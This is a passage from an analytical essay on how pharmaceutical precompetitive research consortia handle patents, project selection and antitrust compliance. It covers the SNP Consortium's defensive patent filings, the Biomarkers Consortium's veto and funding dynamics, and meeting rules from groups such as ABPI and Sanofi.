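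No sponsor saw the data early. Contract laboratories found the SNPs, and a data centre held the results until they had been checked and mapped. The consortium then released them to the companies and the public at the same time, roughly every three months. This was much slower than the Human Genome Project's 24-hour rule, but the delay gave members no lead because it applied to them too. The Accelerating Medicines Partnership's later rule of publishing before use has a similar purpose.

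Morgan stresses the importance of agreeing that nobody would have prior access, but Contreras and Vertinsky would allow members a period of exclusive access if researchers need it to publish first. That is a reasonable concession to academics, whose careers depend on publishing, but even a few months could matter to a company choosing its next project.

### File, publish, abandon

Publishing a discovery does not by itself keep it free to use, because a scientist can file a patent application, describe the invention in a journal and later charge everyone who uses it. The consortium also worried that an outsider might download the SNPs, obtain some form of legal protection and sell the data back to the companies that had paid for them. Morgan recalls that senior executives did not want to explain that to their boards.

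Patent offices are supposed to reject an application if an earlier public document, known as prior art, already describes the invention. In principle, the consortium could have created prior art just by putting its SNPs in a public database. But patent examiners often found it inconvenient to search databases outside their own office, and it could be hard to prove exactly when someone had uploaded a particular SNP.

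The consortium prohibited the academic researchers who found and mapped the SNPs from patenting them, and it released the data publicly. It also put the same data where patent examiners would look:

1. **File.** It sent the US patent office applications describing each batch of newly mapped SNPs, which gave them an official date.
2. **Publish.** The patent office made the applications public. At first, this required converting them into "statutory invention registrations". A 1999 law then provided for the publication of ordinary applications after 18 months.
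3. **Abandon.** The consortium dropped the published applications, so it never owned a patent on any SNP, but the documents stayed in the office's files.

Suppose the consortium applied for a patent on a SNP in January 2001, without intending to own the patent, and a biotechnology firm tried to patent the same SNP that June. The patent office would publish the consortium's application in about July 2002, and an examiner could then use its January filing date to reject the firm's claim.

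The rules left everyone, including members, free to patent discoveries they made with the map, such as a diagnostic test or a drug. This appealed to the companies, which gave up patents on information they all needed but could still patent their products. It also suited the Wellcome Trust, which opposed patents on the human sequence itself but considered them entirely appropriate for proteins and treatments derived from it.

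Lawyers from each company and the trust designed the arrangement with outside lawyers, whom Morgan describes as very expensive, and they took a long time to agree. He says that it worked, though nobody can know how many patents others would have obtained without it. The danger of such patents has since diminished in the United States, where the Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that naturally occurring human DNA sequences cannot be patented, although some methods of using them still may be.

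### From a genetic map to drug side effects

Defensive patenting protects a consortium's own discoveries, but it is less useful against outsiders who combine the free data with their own and patent any new discoveries that result.

The International HapMap Project, a public effort to map patterns of human genetic variation, faced this problem soon afterwards. NHGRI, the US government's genome research institute, says that some people called the practice "parasitic patenting". To prevent it, the project made users accept a free licence with a mouse click before they could see certain data about individuals' DNA. Users had to promise not to stop others from using the data, and to share the data only with people who had made the same promise. Because of the second promise, nobody could copy the data into a fully open database. The licence was meant to be temporary, according to the Sanger Institute's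 *International HapMap Consortium Releases All Data to the Public* (2004).

The Serious Adverse Events Consortium combined defensive patenting with a promise from users. Fierce Biotech's *FDA teams with pharma to find markers for adverse drug events* described it at its launch as open-access research. Three more drug companies and the Wellcome Trust joined the original six after a preliminary round of research. The FDA advised the consortium without becoming a member.

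This consortium looks for associations, for example that people with a certain genetic variant are more likely to suffer liver damage from a certain drug. An association is closer to a product than a map is. Whoever patented an association might be able to charge hospitals for testing their patients, or charge every company that makes a similar drug.

The consortium files US patent applications on the DNA markers it identifies and abandons them after publication, as the SNP Consortium did. Its members and scientific collaborators agree not to patent the associations they find with its support. Anyone who uses the data must agree not to seek patents on markers or associations disclosed in the data or derived from them. Users also may not seek any other patent that would block access to the data or their use.

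Members may still patent later inventions that the findings make possible. If the consortium discovered that a variant raises the risk of liver damage from an antibiotic, a member could not patent the variant or its link to the damage, but it could use the finding to design and patent a safer antibiotic. Diagnostic tests are harder to judge. A patent on a faster way of reading DNA would probably be acceptable, but one covering every possible test for the variant would stop others from using the discovery.

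According to Contreras and Vertinsky, this commitment eases antitrust concerns about rivals coordinating their research, and the consortium's tax-exempt charitable status also depends on it. Members would therefore find it hard to claim the results for themselves later.

### Patents with access for members

The Predictive Safety Testing Consortium allows patents on jointly developed tests as long as the other members get access, as Pink Sheet's *Critical Path Consortium To Allow Patents But Preserve Access For Partners* reports.

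This probably made it easier to recruit companies, which might have hesitated to contribute their own methods if they had to give up all rights to the improvements. The rule also protects members from one another, because a partner's patent can't prevent them from using a test they helped improve.

A duty to give members access does not help a company outside the consortium. The patent owner might charge that company for a licence or refuse to grant one. If regulators came to prefer the new test, the company would be at a disadvantage each time it submitted a drug for review. The EU's exemption for joint research has the same limitation, since it guarantees members access but does not require them to publish.

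Contreras and Vertinsky suggest a compromise for consortia that cannot limit patents. Members would license any patents critical to research broadly and non-exclusively, much as companies do when their patents cover part of a technical standard. Outsiders would still pay, but no member could pick which competitors got the test. The lung cancer venture discussed earlier, which kept its results from two smaller rivals, would need at least this licensing commitment to address the harm to them.

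Even mild restrictions may discourage people from using a result. Müller and colleagues report that legal restrictions on access to compounds acting on nuclear hormone receptors, a family of proteins, significantly reduced how often those compounds appeared in later research. The seven companies that donated chemical probes therefore agreed to distribute them under a simple online agreement and through commercial suppliers. The owners of a safety test have a similar reason to keep its terms simple if it is to become standard across the industry.

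### When sharing rules favour large companies

Rules that require members to share data and give up patent rights can also harm competition. Contreras and Vertinsky illustrate this with a hypothetical Alzheimer's venture. In it, six of the largest drug companies, which together do 65% of the private research on treatments for the disease, invite the whole industry to join them. Four of the six already sell drugs that reduce symptoms or delay the disease but do not cure it.

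The founders offer other members all their data from past trials of failed Alzheimer's drugs, along with whatever they know or learn about new biomarkers. In return, each member must share all its research results within the venture's scope and let the others use any relevant patents without paying. Only members receive the results. The venture has no end date, and members can dissolve it only by a unanimous vote.

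There is a good case for this arrangement, since anyone can join and better biomarkers might allow companies to try more approaches. But it would put a start-up at a disadvantage if its only valuable asset were a patented blood test for early Alzheimer's. If the start-up joined, six of the largest companies in the industry could use the test for free. Those companies give up patents too, but they can afford to because they make their money from drugs. If the start-up stayed out, it would have to compete without the trial data that its rivals have.

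Contreras and Vertinsky also worry that members may reveal how they design and select their projects, and that large companies may give up patents selectively to weaken competitors, a concern Vertinsky raised in an earlier article.

This objection is strong against the Alzheimer's venture but weaker against the SNP Consortium. The start-up could have downloaded the SNP map without joining anything or giving up its patent. Much of the harm in the hypothetical comes from keeping the results inside the group and requiring companies to give up patent rights to join. If the six companies published the results instead, the start-up could use them and still sell its test.

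Publication does not help a company that sells the information itself. In 1998 the private company Celera set out to sequence the human genome in competition with the public project. When a group of the largest potential customers pays to give a genetic map away, anyone selling a similar map will struggle to charge much for it. *NIH data and resource sharing, data release and intellectual property policies*, written from within the agency, raises the broader concern that limiting companies' ability to patent or license later uses could unintentionally hold back development.

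For a basic map, the benefits of free release probably outweigh that loss. One good map can serve everybody, and without free release, drug companies might have had to negotiate with the owners of thousands of variants. This is less clear for a diagnostic test, because someone has to pay to turn a published biomarker into a reliable product. The SNP Consortium and the Serious Adverse Events Consortium dealt with this by keeping the basic findings free and allowing patents on later inventions.

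A venture that depends on contributions can also ask less of its contributors. Morgan describes plans for a British database of DNA from 500,000 volunteers, whose users would have to add any new data they generated from it. This requirement is easier on a small company than having to license patents it already owned. The Alzheimer's venture could adopt a similar rule, set an end date and let members leave when they wanted to pursue their own projects.

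## How committees decided which projects were in scope

Consortium members have to choose a project before they can settle what to share in it, and a committee usually makes the choice. Committee members argue from conflicting definitions of "precompetitive", but the outcome also depends on who can propose a project, who can block it and who is willing to pay for it.

The Biomarkers Consortium has published its procedure in some detail. The consortium tests whether biomarkers are reliable enough to use in drug trials, medical care and regulators' decisions. The Foundation for the National Institutes of Health (FNIH), a charity that Congress created to support the NIH, has managed the consortium since it began in 2006. FNIH's *Founding Partners* lists the other founders as the NIH, the FDA and PhRMA, the US drug industry's trade association. Oxford Global (2019) reports that the consortium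 had launched more than 30 projects by 2019.

### From idea to approval

Any researcher can propose a project. According to FNIH, the researcher first contacts the manager for one of four steering committees, which cover cancer, inflammation and immunity, metabolic disorders, and neuroscience. Each committee includes people from universities, government, industry and non-profit groups. The committees can also start projects themselves.

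Wholley (2011), in *Building Consortia for Enhanced Predictive, Diagnostic, and Therapeutic Care*, sets out the steps that follow.

| Step | Who is responsible | What they consider |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Steering committee | Scientific merit, feasibility and whether the work is precompetitive |
| Project plan | Steering committee and project team | Methods, budget, timetable, patents, data sharing, privacy and legal review |
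| Final approval | Executive committee and funders | Quality of the plan and whether the money is there |
| Launch | Project team | Contracts and management |

The steering committee decides whether an idea is precompetitive before anyone writes a detailed plan. According to Mayrand-Chung's *The Biomarkers Consortium*, the NIH in about 2008 took "precompetitive" to mean that a project should aim to produce public knowledge, not new intellectual property. Companies could later build commercial tests on that knowledge. Several companies could therefore jointly study whether a protein in the blood predicts a drug's effect, but they presumably could not use the consortium to develop a test kit for sale.

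The Biomarkers Consortium's *General Intellectual Property and Data Sharing Principles* (2020) requires each project plan to identify the existing data the project needs and ask for no more than that. Members must disclose relevant patents by the time the plan reaches the executive committee. If several companies contribute data, they consult FNIH's antitrust lawyers about how far to combine the figures, and should hide which company supplied which figures. No project may start until the executive committee authorises it.

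In 2011 that committee had 15 members. FNIH, the NIH and the FDA had three each, and the chairman was one of FNIH's three. One member came from the federal agency that runs Medicare and one from a group that campaigns for medical research. Industry had four, including one from a biotechnology trade association, so it could not have won a vote on its own.

A majority was not enough to approve a project, because any founding member could veto it for any reason. Drawing on 36 interviews with senior leaders of the consortium, Knight, Cutcher-Gershenfeld and Mittleman (2015) describe this veto in *The Art of Managing Complex Collaborations*. They thought the government needed it more than industry did, because the NIH and the FDA cannot join in work that conflicts with their missions or with federal priorities. The companies' trade association was a founder, so the companies had a veto collectively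 but not individually.

Nobody had used the veto by 2015. Knight and colleagues view it favourably, as a reassurance that let the parties work together, but one of them, Mittleman, had run the NIH's partnership programme and was not a detached observer. Even an unused veto can discourage people from proposing anything they expect a founder to reject.

### Four companies' diabetes trials

The consortium's first completed project used the kind of data that companies normally guard. GlaxoSmithKline, Eli Lilly, Merck and Roche had run phase 2 trials of diabetes drugs called PPAR agonists, but had published relatively little about them. The companies wanted to know whether adiponectin, a blood protein, could show early in treatment which patients would benefit.

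Wagner's *FNIH Biomarkers Consortium Adiponectin Project* describes the work from Merck's side. The companies found trials with suitable data on about 2,000 patients. The NIH's diabetes institute and Quintiles, a research contractor, analysed the pooled data without knowing which company's drug each patient had taken. The project team then reviewed the results and made them public. The project took about two years, partly because the companies struggled to negotiate a data-sharing plan that was legally acceptable to all of them. The consortium kept the plan as a template for later projects.

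The scientific result was modest. The change in adiponectin after six to eight weeks correlated at −0.21 with the change in long-term blood sugar after 24 to 52 weeks, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. For an ordinary fasting glucose test, the figure was 0.49. When the analysts also used each patient's starting level, the two tests predicted who would respond about equally well. Doctors already had a test that worked at least as well as adiponectin, which Wagner calls a robust predictor of the response to these drugs.

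The analysts had only blinded, combined data, a precaution that protected the companies but made it hard to work out how the effect varied with dose. The trials also had no measurements from before the sixth week, so nobody could tell whether adiponectin would have given an earlier warning than glucose.

### Approved projects that nobody would pay for

No founder vetoed a project, but approval did not guarantee that one would go ahead. In February 2010 the executive committee approved a plan to develop ways of measuring pain and the effect of painkillers with medical imaging. A year later, Wholley expected work on it to stop because funders were not interested. The consortium was also looking to reduce the cost or scope of a computer model of atherosclerosis (the clogging of arteries) that would have drawn on data from companies' trials. A $3.25 million study of kidney safety tests in patients,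 approved in August 2010, was still short of money the following March.

Even without a veto, a company can help stop a project by not funding it. It does not have to explain whether it found the project unpromising, could not afford it or saw it as a threat to one of its own drugs.

The executive committee had already tried to choose projects that would attract more support. Until January 2008 the consortium had relied entirely on outside proposals. The committee then decided that its own people should also look for "high impact" projects that industry, government, universities and non-profit groups could all support. Mayrand-Chung lists seven criteria for these projects. For example, a project had to be fundable, and ideally it would lead a regulator to accept a biomarker within three years. The criteria improved a project's chances of being funded, but they also favoured questions that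 every powerful group already wanted answered.

Even so, the committee also chose some less cautious projects. One of the high-impact proposals became I-SPY 2, a breast cancer trial that the consortium approved in September 2009. Doctors would sort patients by their biomarkers and give them either standard treatment or one of up to 12 new drugs. As results came in, they would use them to decide which drugs later patients were most likely to receive. Several definitions of "precompetitive" would exclude a trial of companies' own drugs, but the committee presumably thought that the biomarkers and the trial's design were useful enough to everyone to justify it.

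### The Accelerating Medicines Partnership

AMP's original plan was also wider than its members would pay for. Collins started pressing companies in 2011 to look for drug targets together. According to Fortune's *Can drugmakers find profit in collaboration* (2014), much of the discussion that followed was about whether this would be good for business. Collins wanted more than ten companies to look for clues to all diseases, but the companies were less enthusiastic. The partners then planned to include schizophrenia, but dropped it when fewer than four companies volunteered to pay.

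Researchers had plenty of data on the four diseases that remained, patients badly needed better treatments, and companies had a record of expensive failures. Collins said there were already promising leads, but that no company seemed able to make the most of them alone. A company gave up less by cooperating on these diseases than on one where it expected to beat its competitors.

The NIH and the companies split the cost almost equally. Patient groups gave $1.6 million, less than 1% of the total, but had seats on the committees. Contreras and Vertinsky describe three programmes, one of which covers both arthritis and lupus. Each programme has its own budget, its own milestones and a steering committee with representatives from the NIH, the FDA, the companies and patient organisations. An executive committee with the same mix oversees all three, and FNIH manages the partnership.

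The Alzheimer's programme received most of the money. Its scientists looked for biomarkers in four NIH-funded trials to delay or prevent the disease, and studied brain tissue to check possible drug targets. They also planned to test partners' compounds against new targets, which brought the work close to the companies' own drug research. In the diabetes programme, partners pooled genetic and clinical data on patients. The arthritis and lupus programme examined individual cells from patients' tissue and blood.

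AMP's rule requires partners to publish findings before using them in their own projects. If the partners found a promising target in March and published it in September, a member could start its own project in September, when any outside company could start too. The member could then compete freely and could reportedly claim rights to the drugs it developed. The rule denies members a formal head start, but their scientists would still have had six months to think about the target.

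The partnership added Parkinson's disease in 2018. In 2020 it began a programme on schizophrenia, which it had left out in 2014 for lack of interest, and in 2021 it added gene therapies for rare diseases.

### When companies choose the topics

In Europe's Innovative Medicines Initiative, companies propose research topics, and universities and other public bodies then bid to work on them. The organisers invite the teams behind several viable bids to negotiate with the companies, and one combined group receives the funding (Morrison, 2017, *A good collaboration is based on unique contributions from each side*).

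Having rival companies propose topics together avoids much of the argument over what counts as precompetitive, because companies willing to propose a topic jointly have in effect agreed that it is. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Establishing Precompetitive Collaborations to Stimulate Genomics-Driven Product Development* (2011), Martin Yuille called this an operational way of defining the boundary.

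The drawback is that if the companies leave out a question they would rather nobody studied, academics cannot bid to study it. Outsiders also have no rejected proposal to examine, whereas in the Biomarkers Consortium they might.

Public money also pays for much of the research on the companies' chosen topics. Morrison worked on StemBANCC, a project in which 22 public institutions and 12 companies set out to create 1,500 lines of stem cells for testing drugs. The European Commission provided €26 million of the project's €55.6 million budget. Drug companies contributed staff time and other resources worth €21.5 million but received no public funding. The cells were to be available to other researchers by the end of the project, so the public would get something for its money. But Morrison points out that shared tools like these depend on assumptions about which future research is worth doing.

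Companies sometimes used this power to allow large or risky projects. The late-stage antibiotic trials, for example, were part of a programme whose budget could reach €500 million, according to Goldman and colleagues.

TransCelerate gives companies even more control, because only companies that develop drugs can join. Its members work on shared problems in running trials, and pool some control-arm data. One problem is obtaining comparator drugs, the existing medicines against which companies test new ones. Through a TransCelerate network, members buy these directly from one another, which reduces delays and the risk of counterfeits. To join the network, a company needs approval from its current members and must supply information in return.

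A company's research spending determines its type of membership in TransCelerate. According to the consortium, employees of companies in the top two tiers can serve on its board and oversight committee, but employees of associate members cannot. One practical reason is that the upper tiers must also supply staff to do the work. As a result, companies with smaller research budgets can contribute to projects without having a say on the committees that govern them.

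### Safeguards against capture

Consortia have tried several ways to stop one member or group from taking control. Contreras and Vertinsky report that the SNP Consortium's chairman was also its chief executive and only employee, and did not belong to any of the member organisations. Each paying member had one seat on the board, although the Wellcome Trust had given several times as much as any drug company. Equal seats prevented the largest donor from dominating, but gave the drug companies ten of the eleven founding seats.

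The FDA advises the Serious Adverse Events Consortium without being a member, but it is a founder of the Biomarkers Consortium and has a veto there, so it can stop an unsuitable project early. Knight and colleagues also found that companies came to understand regulators' thinking better, and that the FDA learned sooner about new science. However, the FDA may later have to judge a biomarker from a project that its own officials helped to approve, whereas an adviser can keep more distance from such projects.

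The Biomarkers Consortium also relies on staff and lawyers who work for FNIH rather than for a member. This matters because a party with a hidden motive can delay a decision or cut discussion short. Knight and colleagues advise consortia to ask why someone suddenly wants more debate or quicker action.

There appears to be no documented case of a company blocking a project in these consortia to protect one of its drugs. This is only weak evidence that it never happened, because a company could get the same result by withholding money or data, or by never suggesting the topic. But in most of the known cases where a project's scope was narrowed, there is a simpler explanation: too few companies wanted to pay. The diabetes project and I-SPY 2 also suggest that projects could survive even when they threatened companies' commercial interests.

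### How companies judged what was safe to share

Companies made many of these decisions internally. Companies in the Biomarkers Consortium saw biomarkers as tools outside their main business that they could develop more cheaply together without losing much competitive advantage. One industry member told Knight and colleagues that his company had set up an internal forum for such projects. An employee who supported a project applied, colleagues decided whether it was good for the company, and the finance department set aside a protected budget.

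Project scientists often could not make decisions alone. In an early Biomarkers Consortium project, team members from the FDA and industry asked whether they could consult colleagues at their own organizations, which the confidentiality policy did not clearly allow. The executive committee quickly wrote a new agreement allowing it. The project got better advice as a result, but more people inside each company could see what the other participants had shared.

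A company could also help without sharing anything secret. In Vol-PACT, a Biomarkers Consortium project on using images to measure tumours, some companies supplied raw data and a similar number provided money (Diagnostics World News, 2019).

The National Academies' *Requisites for Successful Precompetitive Collaboration* (2011) reports that companies drew the boundary in different places and that there were also tensions within companies. Some speakers at the workshop it describes wanted to treat early trials that test whether a drug works in patients as precompetitive. Stephen Eck, an Eli Lilly executive who sat on the Biomarkers Consortium's executive committee, objected that a drug that succeeded in an open trial would immediately become generic, and nobody would pay for phase 3.

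Companies sometimes changed their minds about what they were willing to release. Eight large companies eventually provided 58 abandoned drugs for outside scientists to study, according to Fortune, though people had told Collins when he first proposed the idea that companies would never agree. In 2013 the NIH approved trials of nine of the compounds for new uses.

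## How antitrust policies, lawyers and meeting rules policed the boundary

Once a committee has approved a project, scientists from rival companies may spend years discussing it. Nobody can check a conversation in advance as they could a data file, so consortia adopted antitrust policies that set rules for members' conduct at meetings, and relied on lawyers to enforce them.

The SNP Consortium had compliance guidelines from its first year, 1999. Contreras and Vertinsky report that these prohibited members from exchanging competitive information in connection with any consortium activity, or colluding under its auspices. The Serious Adverse Events Consortium adopted a similar ban and measures to reduce both the risk and the appearance of collusion. A lawyer takes part in all its board meetings, and in 2016 that lawyer was Contreras.

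The Biomarkers Consortium agreed its antitrust policy with an unusually large group. According to slides on the National Academies' website, it negotiated the policy in advance with representatives of its managing foundation, the NIH, the FDA and two industry associations. Project teams could then start work without arguing over antitrust rules each time.

### What the policies contain

Few drug research consortia appear to publish their antitrust policies, but PACT does. The consortium, which has a website at Tufts University, studies decentralised clinical trials, in which patients take part partly or entirely from home. PACT's four-sentence *Anti-Trust Statement* (2024) describes the work as precompetitive and commits the consortium to "strict compliance" with US antitrust law and to publishing what its members learn. Participants agree to raise any doubts about a discussion and look for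 a remedy together.

Trade associations publish much more detail about their antitrust rules than research consortia do. Their members mostly discuss legislation and public policy, so these rules are only indirect evidence of what happens in a research consortium. But the same companies belong to both kinds of group, and at least one large company, Sanofi, applies the same guidelines to both. Its *Collective initiatives among competitors* (2024) covers trade associations, working groups and consortia, and applies to research staff as well as sales teams. Sanofi's antitrust lawyers must also review research collaborations separately.

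The table compares four research consortia with the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry, whose current rules are in its *Competition law rules and procedures*.

| Organisation | Main rule on information | Who watches for problems |
|---|---|---|
| SNP Consortium | No exchange of competitive information in any consortium activity | Not known |
| Serious Adverse Events Consortium | No exchange of competitive information | A lawyer, at all board meetings |
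| PACT | General promise to obey US antitrust law | The participants |
| IQ Consortium | Text does not appear to be public | A law firm that runs the consortium's office |
| ABPI | No discussion of individual prices, costs or future plans without legal advice | A named ABPI representative at each meeting |

Companies can easily sign a general ban, but a toxicologist must then work out what "competitive information" means. The ABPI's list is more helpful, since she can tell that a delayed trial is part of a company's future plans. PACT's statement is the least helpful, although PACT's members study how to run trials and may have fewer secrets to protect.

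### Before the meeting

Sanofi requires employees who meet competitors to complete online training once a year, then fill in a questionnaire about the groups they attend. The company uses the answers to compile a list of all these groups for its antitrust department.

Employees must also check a group's safeguards before its first meeting, and again before an existing group starts a new project. Sanofi expects each group to have:

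- a written explanation of how competition law applies to its work
- written rules for running meetings
- confirmation that someone has reviewed its purpose under competition law
- a person responsible for monitoring compliance

If any are missing, Sanofi's lawyers can ask the group to add them, and the company can stop taking part. This gives a consortium a practical reason to adopt good rules, because it may otherwise lose a large member. It also helps explain why different groups' policies address many of the same issues.

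The ABPI circulates an agenda before every meeting, and anyone worried about an item can contact its legal director. EPCA, a petrochemical industry association, has staff or outside lawyers review agendas before they go out, according to its *Dos & Don'ts*.

When a lawyer reviews a drug consortium's agenda before a meeting, they can narrow vague items. Suppose a working group on kidney damage plans to discuss "updates from members". Scientists could reasonably take that to include their current projects. A lawyer might change it to "results from completed rat studies". Members would then know what to prepare, and the chair would have a reason to interrupt anyone who started talking about a clinical trial.

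### The opening statement and the forbidden subjects

Meetings under these rules typically open with a short reminder of competition law, which Sanofi expects every group to give. *Association Antitrust Reminders and Meeting Guidelines*, a model text for trade associations, tells participants not to discuss prices "seriously or in jest". The warning about jokes is sensible, because an investigator who later reads a remark about raising prices in someone's notes may not be able to tell that it was a joke.

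The ABPI bars members from ever using a meeting to fix prices, limit supply, divide up markets or organise boycotts. It requires them to take legal advice before discussing other subjects, such as a company's costs, production or plans. This second rule matters more to a research consortium, whose scientists have little reason to discuss prices but may need some information about one another's compounds.

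How much detail a person gives can matter more than the subject. In one of Sanofi's examples, an employee can say that artificial intelligence is important to the company and that it plans to invest substantially, but should not say that the company will spend €50 million on a logistics system next year, expects a 20% gain in profitability, and will use the system to offer discounts in Spain and Italy. Similarly, a toxicologist could say that her company worries about liver damage, but not that it has postponed a particular hepatitis drug for that reason.

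Some associations also list subjects that are safe to discuss. The Swiss chemical and pharmaceutical association scienceindustries (2023) generally sees no problem with technical discussions of health and safety, as long as the information is not confidential. That condition works for a trade association, but a consortium may exist to share confidential test results. Such a consortium cannot copy the association's rules unchanged, and has to tell its scientists which confidential facts the project needs.

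### Lawyers in the room or on call

The Serious Adverse Events Consortium could have a lawyer at every board meeting because it had one board and a limited number of members. This would be much harder for the IQ Consortium, in which drug companies work on shared scientific and regulatory problems. By 2020 it had nearly 40 member companies, more than 1,700 participating scientists and over 90 working groups (BioPharm International, 2020).

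The law firm Faegre Drinker serves as the IQ Consortium's secretariat, where it handles administration, provides legal support and oversees antitrust compliance. Because the firm does both administrative and legal work, its lawyers are well placed to spot a problem in a working group's paperwork before the group meets. Each working group writes a charter that sets out its timetable and expected results. A more senior scientific group monitors its progress, and the board reviews all the work once a year. A lawyer can check a group's discussions against its charter by reading written reports instead of attending every meeting, though a report may leave out a careless remark.

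The ABPI instead makes one of its representatives responsible for compliance at each meeting. EPCA tells members not to attend its meetings unless one of its staff is present. These arrangements cost less than sending a lawyer each time, and someone who knows the industry is more likely than a competition lawyer to notice when scientific details identify a company's drug. A working group that discusses unreleased compounds probably needs both a lawyer and someone who knows the industry.

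### What to do when someone says too much

Suppose a scientist at a working group meeting mentions that her company has stopped dosing patients in a trial, and another member company has a similar drug. That company's scientist did not ask for the information and would probably prefer to let the remark pass, but the rules require him to react.

Under the ABPI's procedure, someone at a meeting can ask the chair to suspend the discussion until the group has legal advice. EPCA, like the European Commission, advises its members to object on the record and leave if the discussion continues. EPCA adds that the minutes should note their departure. *Standard-Setting Organizations Can Be Risky Business* (2013), written by the US law firm Davis Wright Tremaine for companies that develop technical standards together, recommends also recording the reason for leaving.

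Staying silent is risky even when an improper remark is accidental. The ABPI and Sanofi both warn that a company can break the law if its employee hears an improper discussion and does not object, even if the employee takes no part in it. A recorded objection also helps a company rebut the presumption in EU law that it used what it heard.

PACT's rule that participants resolve doubts together is easier on working relationships. Scientists may be more willing to speak up if they are asking the group for help than if they are putting a colleague's mistake on record. But resolving doubts together leaves each company with weaker evidence that it objected, so a cautious company would still want its own note of what happened.

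The scientist who objected still knows what was disclosed. If he helps decide the future of his company's similar drug, the company may have to keep him out of that decision for a while. The published meeting rules cover how to stop a disclosure in much more detail than what to do about people who have already heard it.

### Minutes and other records

After an ABPI meeting, the group and the association's representative both approve the minutes. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine recommends that lawyers review minutes where appropriate. It explains that agendas and minutes together create a record of what a committee considered and, by implication, what it did not. The firm also advises representatives to keep their own records of what they did.

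That record is useful only if it is accurate. A lawyer reviewing minutes can correct a misleading phrase, but deleting an improper exchange leaves the company worse off if someone else wrote it down. Sanofi warns its employees that competition authorities can search offices and private homes and seize laptops, phones, private emails and chat messages. They can also seize AI-generated minutes, which may include remarks that a human note-taker would miss or omit, so the official minutes have to record accurately what went wrong.

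### Coffee breaks and chat groups

Most of these precautions stop working when the formal meeting ends. The ABPI's rules therefore also apply to conversations on the way to a meeting and during coffee breaks. The *Competition Guidelines Regarding Meetings* of Innovative Medicines Canada, the Canadian drug industry's association, cover phone calls, video meetings and webinars. Sanofi's rules cover WhatsApp groups.

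Sanofi also points out that an informal conversation may end up on record, because the other person might summarise it in an email to a manager, and an authority might seize that email. That is a good reason to be careful, but a consortium can do little by itself to prevent such conversations. It can refuse to host side meetings, but it can't stop two scientists, who are often friends after years of working together, from having dinner.

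### Who attends

Drug companies mostly send scientists to these working groups. In the IQ Consortium, each company chooses volunteers with expertise in the subject. The consortium sometimes invites academics and regulators to join working groups, but its *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that only employees of member companies can sit on its board or senior scientific groups.

Sending scientists to meetings keeps the people who set prices away from their counterparts at other companies, but it does not remove the danger to competition in research. A toxicologist who knows nothing about planned prices may still know which of her company's compounds is in trouble. In the European exhaust-cleaning cartel, the carmakers reached their understanding in technical meetings, so keeping sales staff out would not have been enough to prevent it.

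A drug consortium might want to exclude people who run competing programmes. If the head of one company's liver drug project hears that a rival's project has stopped, she can change her own plans the next day. Someone from a central toxicology department has less direct control over those plans. However, no drug consortium appears to have published a rule that keeps programme heads out.

A large company may have several toxicologists it could send to a consortium meeting, but in a biotechnology firm with 15 employees, the person who understands the liver results may also run the drug project. Barring project leaders from meetings would then exclude the whole firm. The IQ Consortium admits only companies that are sponsoring at least one trial of a new drug, so every member has a project it might want to protect. A more workable rule might let project leaders attend most meetings but have them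 leave before the group discusses results from a compound that competes with theirs.

### Training and sanctions

Members are responsible for much of their own staff's training. Innovative Medicines Canada's *Competition Guidelines* require member companies to have and enforce compliance programmes, train employees according to their roles, and keep training records.

Sanctions within the groups are less clear. PACT's statement sets no penalty and refers only to seeking a remedy, and the ABPI's procedure focuses on stopping the discussion. A consortium also has reasons not to expel a member over one careless remark, since it would lose that company's money and data and might discourage others from reporting mistakes. The stronger threats, antitrust penalties or a large company's decision to leave, come from outside the consortium.

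### Whether a policy protects a member

Courts have not accepted a compliance policy as a complete defence. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a federal appeals court upheld Hilton's conviction over a boycott of suppliers in Portland, Oregon. Hotels there had agreed to favour suppliers that contributed to a fund for attracting conventions, and Hilton's purchasing agent threatened to stop buying from one that had not paid. The boycott was against company policy and the agent's managers had told him not to take part, but the court held Hilton responsible because he was acting within the scope of his job.

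The organisation that hosts a committee can also be liable for what its members do. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), committee volunteers, including an executive of a competing company, used the society's name to suggest that Hydrolevel's boiler safety device was dangerous. The Supreme Court held the society liable even though it had neither approved their conduct nor gained from it. A consortium therefore has its own reasons to supervise the scientists that companies lend it.

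Neither case involved drug research, but both suggest that written rules are not enough on their own. Good rules may still reduce the consequences of a violation. Since 2019, Justice Department prosecutors have considered a company's compliance programme when deciding whether to bring criminal antitrust charges. Minutes can also help show that a meeting stayed within its agenda, or that a company objected.

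### How well the rules work

The rules probably work best against accidental disclosures. A scientist who has just heard a reminder not to discuss trial plans is less likely to mention one, and a narrow agenda gives her fewer opportunities. The rules can do much less to stop people who want to exchange secrets, since they can talk elsewhere. Nobody appears to have measured either effect in a drug consortium.

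*Laws, Cases and Regulations*, an online guide to consortia of all kinds, gives the rules more credit. It says federal enforcement against consortia is extremely rare because their motives are lawful and they monitor themselves carefully. That may be right, but the small number of cases doesn't prove it. If a scientist didn't object to a rival's improper remark and nobody wrote it down, the authorities would probably never hear of it.

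There is better evidence that the rules are meant to prevent suspicion. The Serious Adverse Events Consortium wanted to reduce the appearance of collusion, and Innovative Medicines Canada tells companies to maintain "a perception of compliance". Preventing suspicion is useful even if no one was going to misbehave, because a company's lawyers are more likely to let its scientists join a group with clear rules. But the rules could also make a risky project look safer than it is, since an approved agenda and perfect minutes do not change what the members have agreed to do.

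### Does legal caution slow the research?

A 2010 Institute of Medicine report, which Contreras and Vertinsky quote, warned that concerns about antitrust law, privacy, conflicts of interest and sharing data across borders can inhibit precompetitive collaborations. The warning groups these concerns together, so it does not show how much delay comes from antitrust law alone. The slow negotiations over data sharing in the Biomarkers Consortium's diabetes project do not show this either, because they may have had as much to do with confidentiality as with competition law.

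Meeting rules such as reading a statement and checking an agenda should add only minutes to a meeting. Postponing a discussion can cause a much longer delay. If a group meets every three months and has to wait until its next meeting for legal advice, one doubtful question delays the discussion by three months. A lawyer on call could often answer the question during a break.

Meeting rules would do more serious harm if they made scientists too cautious to ask useful questions. A toxicologist who sees an odd pattern of injuries needs to ask whether other companies have seen it too. If the only guidance in the opening statement is to avoid "competitive information", she may decide it is safer not to ask, and the group may miss a danger to patients. More specific rules would help by making clear what she can ask as well as what she can't.

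The IQ Consortium began with 13 members and roughly tripled in size in its first ten years, which suggests that close legal supervision does not necessarily drive companies away.

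## How the European Lead Factory pooled secret compound libraries

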